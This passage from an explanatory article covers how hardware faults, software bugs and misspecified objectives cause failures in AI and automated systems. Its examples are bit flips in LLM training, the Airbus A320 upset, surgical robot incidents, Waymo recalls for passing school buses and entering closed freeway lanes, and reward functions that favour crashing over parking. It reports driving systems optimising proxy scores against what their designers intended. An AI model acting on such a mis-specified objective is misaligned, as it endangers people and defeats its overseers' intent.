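Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, ran similar experiments on two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also found that damage in the backward pass depends mainly on the exponents of the gradients. In the forward pass, faults in calculating the "queries" and "keys", which determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others, made training deviate persistently. Altenbernd and colleagues had seen extreme values in the same part of the model, up to about 10^20, but thought that forward-pass faults had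 little influence on later learning.

The evidence on models in use is even more worrying. Sun and colleagues, cited by Altenbernd and colleagues, found that random bit flips significantly degraded the output of language models, and that larger models were no more resilient than small ones. This is consistent with the training results, because a training run can recover from a bad step in later steps, but nothing corrects a damaged parameter in a finished model, and it affects every answer until someone reloads the model.

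### Silent data corruption on real machines

Faults deliberately injected in tests imitate real ones imperfectly. In data centres, the main worry is silent data corruption, in which a processor or memory produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips, but it cannot detect when a processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly.

Engineers at Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in two 2021 papers, *Cores That Don't Count* and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the observation that individual chips can have defects that produce errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use. This is one reason testing misses them. Some of the machines in the 2025 study passed their checks when new and began to fail after use in training.

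Companies that train large models regularly encounter chips that silently corrupt data. Ma and colleagues report that Google estimated one corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. These counts include only events that somebody noticed and traced. Wise cites an estimate that an average GPU has one flipped bit every 3.2 years. At that rate, Meta's GPUs would have had about 740 flips in those 54 days. The comparison is rough, since Meta's chips may differ from the average and many of its six events may have come from defective circuits instead of stray particles. Still, it fits the experimental finding that most flips do no visible harm.

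Researchers rarely get to study real faulty hardware, but a cloud company lent Ma and colleagues 15 machines that it had withdrawn from service because they computed wrong results. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. The healthy machines all produced exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair was corruption from the faulty machine.

Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst one, about 3% of the values in one part of the forward pass were wrong, while other machines made no errors for long stretches. One machine computed some values that were trillions of times too large. Yet the combined effect on the gradient was small. Even at the worst step on the worst machine, the error was only 5.1% of the gradient's size.

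When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly the same on the faulty machines as on the healthy one, although the models' parameters drifted steadily apart. The faults had pushed training towards a different solution that was about as good, much as shuffling the training data in a different order does.

They then trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, further to answer multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%. Most of the models trained on faulty machines scored within a point of that, including the one from the machine with the 5.1% gradient error. But the model from another faulty machine scored zero, even though that machine's gradient error had never exceeded 0.4% in the earlier experiment.

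Timing seems to explain most of the difference. Loss jumped suddenly on several machines during this training. When the jump came midway, training had time to recover, but on the machine whose model scored zero, it came near the end. A small average error therefore offers little reassurance. A normal loss curve doesn't offer much either, because one machine consistently corrupted its calculations without visibly affecting the loss.

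Ma and colleagues trained each model on a single machine, whereas a large training run spreads the work over thousands, which could make a fault less harmful or more so. Averaging gradients across many machines dilutes a small error from one of them, but it also spreads a very large error to all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues report ByteDance's warning that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine in the run.

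### The Airbus A320 grounding

In late 2025, a suspected bit flip led to the grounding of thousands of airliners. The computers involved are automation rather than AI, because they follow control rules that engineers wrote rather than rules learned from data. But a corrupted number leads to a physical movement in the same way it would in a robot.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose pitched down. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

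The autopilot was on, and Wise reports that the flight data recorder showed the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, moving as the aircraft dived. This meant that something had commanded the dive and that turbulence had not caused it. The suspected source was the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), two units that control the elevator and the surfaces that roll the aircraft. Their manufacturer, Thales, examined them and found no physical damage.

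On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It asked airlines to change the software or hardware on the affected aircraft, which numbered about 6,000. Most needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 might need the change, at three hours' work each.

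The evidence for radiation comes from eliminating other causes. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar data centre, SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. An undamaged computer is consistent with this explanation, because a particle can flip a bit without damaging the chip, but it cannot confirm it. SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, because it was not producing a burst of high-energy protons that day. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely.

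Regulators have been more cautious than Airbus. *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, describes an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that, at worst, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. The NTSB's preliminary report mentions a concern about the ELAC software's design. As of August 2026, the NTSB had not published its final report.

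The sources disagree about when control switched from one ELAC to the other. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA, says the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably happened during the switch. In Wise's account, the switch came afterwards and ended the dive. Wise also traces a single proton from an exploding star to one memory cell in the aircraft, but this is a reconstruction of something nobody could have observed.

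If Airbus is right, a random hardware fault exposed a systematic weakness in the software, since particles strike aircraft running every software version, yet going back to the previous version was an acceptable repair. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who has developed safety-critical aircraft software, is surprised that the upset came so soon after the update, and takes this as a sign that bit flips are fairly common in flight and that most aircraft systems cope with them. Daniels guesses that the update added a function whose results the other computer did not check, and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical values.

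In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the particle strike was the fault, the wrong value in the computer was the error, and the movement of the elevator was the failure. A well-designed program would have caught the error before it reached the elevator. The airlines could not stop cosmic rays, so they changed the software that had let the error through.

### Actuators and surgical robots

A jammed actuator can't carry out a correct command. If the cart's brakes jam open, its log records the right distance and the right order to brake, but the cart doesn't slow down. Software can detect this only if the cart also measures its own speed and compares it with the order. If the brakes jam shut, the cart stops, which is safe in a warehouse but would not be on a railway crossing. An actuator can also move without a command, for instance if a short circuit sends full power to a motor. Because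 the software didn't decide on that movement, improving its decisions would not prevent it.

The largest published collection of such events concerns surgical robots. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013. Most surgical robots turn the hand movements of a surgeon at a console into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient, and make no decisions about the operation themselves. If an instrument moves without a command from the surgeon, the cause is therefore very likely a malfunction rather than a bad objective.

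Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions, from a period in which American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. In 1,078 of these reports, which included 52 injuries and two deaths, instruments operated in unintended ways. That category covers uncontrolled movements, instruments that switched themselves on or off, and instruments that did not work, so it overstates how often robots moved on their own. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review by Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, lists one lawsuit over a robot arm that moved spontaneously and cut a patient's liver. The case was settled for $700,000.

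More often, the hardware broke. In 1,557 reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and surgeons usually had to interrupt the operation to find them. Another 1,111 reports described electrical sparks or damaged covers at the instrument's tip. These faults caused 193 injuries, such as burns, more than any other kind of malfunction that Alemzadeh and colleagues counted separately.

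The FDA collects reports of suspected problems, so a report does not prove that the robot caused the harm. Patients also die in operations that involve no machines. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013 and found that half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause. Six listed mistakes by the surgeon or staff, ten listed the patient's health, and the remaining 27 gave no usable cause. By contrast, 62% of the 410 injury reports they reviewed involved a device malfunction. Both sets of explanations warrant some caution because manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of all the reports in the study.

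When a surgical robot detects its own fault, its safety checks raise a system error, and the surgical team has to restart the robot or carry on without it. System errors and video problems made up only 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 59% of the cases in which surgeons switched to another technique. An interruption is usually better than an uncontrolled movement, but it still carries risk for someone under anaesthetic. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon continued by working the robot's camera by hand. The operation ran very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues think that the failed part, poor training and poor troubleshooting all contributed.

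The counts are best read as minimums. The FDA's data show malfunctions in about 0.46% of operations, but hospitals that published their own records found them in 3% on average. Reports rose about 32-fold after 2006, while operations rose tenfold. Reports may have grown faster partly because the manufacturer changed how it reported broken cables and because news coverage prompted more people to report.

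Newer figures are patchy, and Keenan and colleagues still rely on the 2000–2013 data for malfunctions. They add that most American malpractice claims over robotic surgery concern human error rather than the device, although which claims are filed depends partly on what lawyers expect to win.

*Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* (Kirchner, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers a newer type of machine, which guides surgeons as they place screws in the spine. Kirchner and colleagues found 265 events in FDA reports from August 2017 to November 2021. Only 23 were mechanical failures and 18 were software failures. Misplaced screws made up by far the largest group, with 163 events, 14 of which injured nerves. In another 58 events, surgeons noticed that the robot was imprecise before they placed a screw. Kirchner and colleagues could not calculate rates, and their categories mix causes with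 results. A loose joint in the robot's arm, a software error or a slip by the surgeon could each put a screw in the wrong place, and all three would count as a misplaced screw.

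## How does a software fault become wrong behaviour?

A software fault can cause harm even when all the hardware works. The processor carries out its instructions exactly, but the instructions are wrong for the situation. In a robot or driverless car, the software usually consists of several programs, or modules, that pass messages to each other. One estimates where things are, another predicts how they will move, and others plan a path and turn it into steering and braking. The fault may be inside one module, in the timing between two modules, in the settings they load, or in an update to one that changes what another receives.

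### From a line of code to a movement

Suppose the warehouse cart has two range sensors, one on the left and one on the right, and should brake if either detects something closer than 2 metres. The programmer writes "and" instead of "or", so the cart brakes only if both sensors detect something that close. In testing it stops for pallets and walls, which are wide enough for both sensors to detect.

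Then a worker steps out 1.5 metres ahead, on the left. The left sensor correctly measures 1.5 metres, and the right sensor correctly measures 5 metres to the shelf beyond. The software stores both numbers without error. Only the first is below 2, and because the test joins the two conditions with "and", the result is false. The braking module receives no order, so the motor keeps the cart at 2 metres per second, and the cart hits the worker three quarters of a second later. The fault is the word "and", the error is the false result, and the failure is the missing order to brake.

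In a timing fault, the data are correct but arrive late. Suppose the rule is right, but sensor readings queue up in a busy processor, so the braking module gets them 0.4 seconds late. When it receives the reading of 1.5 metres, the cart has moved 80 centimetres and the worker is only 70 centimetres away. The cart needs a metre to stop, so it hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second. The queue forms only when the processor is overloaded, so a test in a quiet aisle would probably miss the problem.

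A wrong configuration can cause the same accident even when the code is correct, and an engineer who reviewed only the code would not find the error. Many machines load their settings from a file so that one program can run several models of machine. If a technician copies the file from a slower cart, which can safely wait to brake until something is half a metre away, the faster cart also starts braking at half a metre and hits the worker at about 1.4 metres per second.

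An update can introduce any of these faults. It can also break a module that nobody edited, if that module relied on how another one used to behave. A learned component can also cause wrong behaviour if its network misreads a scene unlike those in its training data and passes a false description to the planner with high confidence. The planner may then work correctly but plan for a road that doesn't exist.

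### Which faults do developers record?

Most of the systematic evidence comes from open-source projects, where anyone can read the history of repairs. The best-known study of driving software is *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), in which Garcia, Feng and colleagues went through 16,851 changes to the open-source driving systems Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They classified 499 bugs by 13 root causes and 20 symptoms. The two leading causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms and incorrect configurations, each responsible for more than a quarter of the bugs.

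The study is now mainly of historical interest, because driving software has changed a great deal since 2020. Its counts are also a poor measure of danger on the road, because the symptoms include programs that would not compile and so could not drive a car.

*An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) analysed 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, and identified eight types specific to drones, including wrong limits, wrong mathematics, wrong parameters and faulty initialisation. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) covered robots more generally. It collected 221 bugs from seven projects built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of tools for connecting robot modules, and rebuilt each faulty version so that other researchers could run it.

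*Crashing Simulated Planes Is Cheap* (Timperley et al., 2018) found that most of the ArduPilot bugs it examined appeared under simple conditions that a simulator could easily reproduce, though the configuration often mattered. This challenged a common belief that robot bugs show up only in the field. The result is encouraging for faults like the cart's "and", but less so for faults that need an unusual scene, since somebody has to think of the scene before simulating it.

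All of these studies count faults that developers found and repaired in code. If a network fails to recognise a traffic cone, engineers may correct it with new training data, and the code history might show nothing that looks like a bug fix. Recall filings complement these studies because they start from what vehicles did on public roads.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars and carries out these recalls by sending them new software, so the cars rarely have to go back to a garage.

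*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December and NHTSA published, gives the most detailed account of a fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the signals were still active.

The fault arose from two parts of the software. One was an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, by moving any car that was in the way. The other was the module that predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed the module's prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

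With the new predictions, a car waiting at a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then worked as designed and moved the car out of the way, past the bus. The feature's effect changed without anyone having to modify it. Engineers testing each part separately could easily have missed this, because the problem depended on what one part passed to the other.

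In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. By then, media reports had prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation, which it titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out a correction so that its cars would no longer put getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. Its Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after also reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It said the cars' sensors for avoiding people worked throughout, which lowers the risk of a collision but does not make it legal or safe to pass the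 bus.

### Freeways, closed lanes and hand signals

The next recalls concern scenes that the cars may never have handled reliably. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the amended version of Waymo's June 2026 filing, describes 13 occasions when cars drove into freeway construction zones at speed. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps for planned roadworks. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

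Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Fixing the first fault requires better perception, but a car that recognises a row of cones and drives through anyway needs different priorities. The update included both corrections and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

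The June update did not end the problem. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that this happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

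California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The other November recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which something briefly blocked a Waymo's view of the officer whose directions it was following. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

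Press reports disagree about how many cars the November recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites one report of 3,871, but Rivers gives 4,488, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The lower figure almost certainly comes from the June recall, since it appears in Waymo's June filing and in NHTSA's letter acknowledging that recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The higher figure also makes sense because the November recalls cover Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

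| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while the bus's signals were active | Update completed 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered the zones at speed | Update completed 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | In development; cars stay off freeways |
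| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | Update completed 6 November 2026 |

These counts include every car running the software, whether or not it behaved wrongly. Because software faults are systematic, Waymo gave the share of vehicles with the defect as 100% in both the school-bus and construction-zone filings, even though only 13 entries into construction zones led to the second filing.

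The filings also cover different software releases. The school-bus recall covers releases from 20 August to 5 November 2025, so the cars had presumably behaved better before then. Returning to the older release might have worked, as it did for most of the Airbus A320s grounded in late 2025. The construction-zone recall covers releases going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no good version to return to. Its engineers had to add an ability that none of the recalled releases had reliably provided.

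### Why did incidents continue after the repair?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the school-bus correction of November 2025 was an adequate remedy. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also examine what caused these later incidents.

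This does not quite prove that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that a query is not a finding. Without the total, outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

The period after the correction was also much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete. Almost a year then passed before the query, including roughly 35 weeks of school. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 11 in the second, most would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 70%. These counts are invented, and the true rate may have risen instead. Even a lower rate would fall short of the recall's promise to remove the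 behaviour.

Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by accident investigators at the NTSB, describes one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

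Here the car stopped and stayed stopped, as the correction intended. It then moved because a person gave it false information and the software accepted it. Correcting the old priority rule could not have prevented that. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, which may help explain why the scene was confusing. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

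At least three explanations are possible. The correction may have missed some of the scenes that set off the original fault, a different fault may produce the same behaviour, or people may be giving the cars wrong answers. Each needs a different repair, and an investigator could not tell them apart from the number of buses passed. The investigator would need the logs to tell whether a car calculated that it was blocking the bus, failed to detect the signals, or received a wrong answer.

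The Austin school district has documented 19 violations. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all of them after the update, but *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) dates them to the 2025 school year as a whole. The latter fits better with the 12 citations Waymo had linked to the fault by mid-November. Claims Journal reports that in one case a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. A complaint quoted by GovTech describes a similar event and concludes that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

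Waymo replies that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has had no citations since March. That is evidence of improvement, but citations are a weaker measure than incidents because a car can pass a bus without being ticketed, as happened in the first known case. There were also few school buses to pass for much of the summer. According to Wilson, Waymo has also declined requests to keep its cars away from schools while students are arriving and leaving. The company says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether the particular remedy NHTSA is asking about worked.

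The freeway recalls are a clearer example of incomplete repair. After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways of detecting and responding to closures. Seven cars then drove between cones in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June, but 11 more entries followed in the autumn.

The cart's faulty "and" would have been easier to repair than the recognition of construction zones, because changing one word corrects the rule for every scene. Engineers can test improved recognition against recorded zones, but crews arrange cones, signs and trucks differently each night, so a repair that works on every recorded zone may still fail at the next one. I infer this from the sequence of filings, and the public documents do not establish why the autumn entries happened.

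Keeping the cars out of the situation is more dependable, but the company loses business. Waymo did this with freeways in November and had earlier done much the same for floods. In May 2026 it recalled cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a fast road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one. Both measures narrow the operational design domain. As of 30 November 2026, Waymo had not finished its remedy for closed freeway lanes.

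### Is "software defect" the right name?

Wrong behaviour by a self-driving car probably counts as a defect for legal purposes. US vehicle safety law defines a defect to include one in "performance", so a regulator does not have to find a line of code that departs from its specification. If cars repeatedly drive into construction zones, the cause matters less legally than the risk. NHTSA's classification is broader still, and its letter about the construction-zone recall lists the self-driving software under "electrical system".

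The name is much less helpful to an engineer who has to make the repair. Nothing in the school-bus filing suggests that the code departed from what its programmers wrote. The car wrongly estimated that it was impeding the bus, but that mattered only because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying still. Waymo's correction changed that ranking. This is close to an objective mismatch, since the car acted on an order of priorities that its designers did not want in that situation.

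The failure to recognise construction zones fits better among ISO 21448's "functional insufficiencies", such as weak perception. In the flooded lanes, by contrast, the cars could detect the water but didn't respond to it strongly enough.

Hand signals are the hardest case. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. People wave each other through, read faces and improvise when the traffic lights fail. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before moving to California, and no rule had covered the situation, but Hogan slowed down the first time because a police officer swerving across the lanes with lights on clearly didn't want anyone to pass. Hogan expects driverless cars to learn such things one at a time, through successive recalls.

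If so, the missing behaviour is one that nobody had specified and no network had learned. Calling it a defect in the code is misleading, because even a careful programmer would be unlikely to notice it by reading the code. But the lack of a specification can too easily become an excuse. California police routinely use rolling roadblocks, and officers direct traffic by hand in every large city, so a company that sends cars onto those roads can include both in its requirements before an incident happens. It could also have foreseen that a passing truck might hide an officer for a few seconds.

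According to Wilson, Waymo argues that recall procedures suit physical repairs better than software that changes continually. It has a point about the paperwork, because it had already installed two of the four remedies in the table before it filed the recalls. NHTSA holds that a remedy must demonstrably remove the risk, however it reaches the car. The school-bus fault began with an update, and frequent updates also make it harder to demonstrate that a remedy works, because each new release can change the conditions under which an earlier correction worked.

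## How can a system that works as built pursue the wrong objective?

Cart (c) in the warehouse drives too fast to stop for a worker because a fast cart scores higher than a slow one. The ranking that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses was a similar mistake.

### What people value and what the system scores

Let U(a) be the value of an action a to the people responsible for a system, with everything they care about taken into account. Let R(a) be the score that the system gives the same action. R is the proxy. The system takes the action with the highest R, which we can label a_R, while the people would have chosen the action with the highest U, a_U. Their loss is

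U(a_U) − U(a_R)

The loss is zero if the same action has the highest R and the highest U, however much the two scores differ for other actions. But the loss can be large even if R and U are nearly the same for almost every action. One bad action with a very high R is enough, because a system that searches for the highest R will tend to find it.

A car or robot acts many times in a row, so engineers usually score whole trips. In reinforcement learning, a reward function sets how many points each step earns, and software learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write J for the average total per trip. The software searches for the way of driving with the highest J. If J is a poor guide to what people want, even a perfect learning method will produce poor driving.

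R can differ from U because its designers omitted something, measured something badly or gave something the wrong weight. Knox and colleagues give driving examples that fit each case. If a score rewards progress but omits passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake hard because the score doesn't penalize either.

One example of a bad measure is a score that counts the share of the route a car completes. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both average 50%, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels, and most commuters would probably agree.

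A score with the wrong weights includes the right things and measures them properly but trades them off badly, for example by penalizing crashes too little. Omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Cart (c)'s score ignores near misses, but subtracting a thousandth of a delivery for each one would barely change how the cart drives. The difference matters mainly to whoever has to find the mistake, since only the tiny weight appears in the formula.

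### One crash every 50 kilometres

Suppose a driving system earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 points per crash. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes once every 50 kilometres also scores 0, because each crash cancels the points earned since the last one. A car that crashes once every 51 kilometres gains a net 1 point over that distance, so it scores higher than a parked car.

Knox and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation, which also works when a parked car loses points for wasting time. They look for the probability p of a successful trip at which

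G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and assume that a crash happens halfway. With trips of 10 kilometres, a success scores 10 and a crash scores 5 − 50, or −45, so p is 45/55, about 82%. That means 4.5 successful trips for each crash. The successful trips cover 45 kilometres and the interrupted one covers 5, which again makes 50.

Human drivers crash far less often. American vehicles travelled 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and a National Safety Council summary puts 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes that year. That is one crash per vehicle every 484,000 kilometres. Dividing the distance by NHTSA's 6.18 million crashes instead gives 858,000 kilometres, but many crashes involve two or more vehicles, and the example is about a single car. The Council's wider estimate, which includes unreported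 crashes, lowers the figure to about 228,000 kilometres, which is still some 4,500 times the distance between crashes that the score requires.

The 50-kilometre figure matters when driving more safely means covering less distance. It doesn't predict how often the car would crash, because a car that can avoid a crash without losing distance will score higher by avoiding it. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash lowers this car's score by 0.05 points on average, so the car scores higher by taking the risk whenever doing so gains it more than 50 metres. To set the threshold at the average American vehicle's rate of police-reported crashes, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 50 points to about 484,000.

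### How did published reward functions do?

Knox and colleagues applied this test to research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They could test the reward functions in nine of the ten.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination than to a parked car. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

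One of the six reward functions subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but it also awarded points equal to the car's speed in kilometres per hour, ten times a second. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car earned back the 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated that driving half a kilometre and then crashing scored 16,900 points after all penalties, while staying parked scored 0.

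The other two reward functions scored parking above a trip sure to end in a crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash under each and still score as well as a parked one. The stricter function belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving slowly through crowds. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second, or about 2,300 at the system's average speed. It also subtracts points for time, so a car that stays parked until the two-minute limit loses 120, while a successful 40-metre trip loses only about 31. Each success therefore saves about 89 points compared with parking, and 25 successes save enough to offset a crash. Those 25 trips and the half-trip that ends in the crash total 1.02 kilometres, so a car that crashes once in that distance scores about as well as one that stays parked.

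For comparison, Knox and colleagues used crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). They also roughly estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming that alcohol multiplies a teenager's risk by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. Knox and colleagues put the gap between LeTS-Drive's threshold and the drunk teenagers' rate at a factor of 2,000, although the rates they used give a figure nearer 3,000.

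| Driver or reward function | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Reward function for crossing intersections (Knox and colleagues) | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive reward function (Knox and colleagues) | 1.02 |
| Example with +1 per kilometre and −50 per crash | 50 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16–17, rough estimate | 3,000 |
| US driver aged 16–17, 2014–2015 (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety) | 112,000 |
| Average US vehicle, 2024, with unreported crashes (National Safety Council) | 228,000 |
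| Average US vehicle, 2024, police-reported crashes only | 484,000 |
| US driver aged 50–59, 2014–2015 (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety) | 511,000 |

The results for the reward functions depend on guesses. Knox and colleagues often had to assume a trip length or speed, and for LeTS-Drive they treated the time limit as the end of the trip, which it was not in the original system. A simulated bump at walking pace also isn't equivalent to a crash reported to the police. Still, better guesses would have to change the results by a factor of thousands for any of the nine reward functions to pass. More importantly, these were research prototypes from 2020 or earlier, so the results are evidence of how researchers wrote reward functions then and don't tell us anything about the software in today's driverless taxis.

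Knox and colleagues argue that the true objective, including the crash penalty, should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They accept the practical argument for a small penalty, which is that a beginner crashes constantly and the software may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. To avoid this, designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it step by step to its proper value.

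Many of the papers also measured the wrong things. In at least 13 of the 19, the reward function included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as the results people want. Hints speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. According to the paper on the racing game, its cars took worse lines through the track because the reward kept pulling them back to the centre.

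Few of these choices seem to have come from a principle. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest giving every outcome a monetary value instead, so that the weights come from outside the experiment. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. This would help with the weights but would not reveal an outcome that the designers had forgotten to price.

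### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Researchers usually study commercial software without access to its internals, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' later medical records.

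The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race as an input. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

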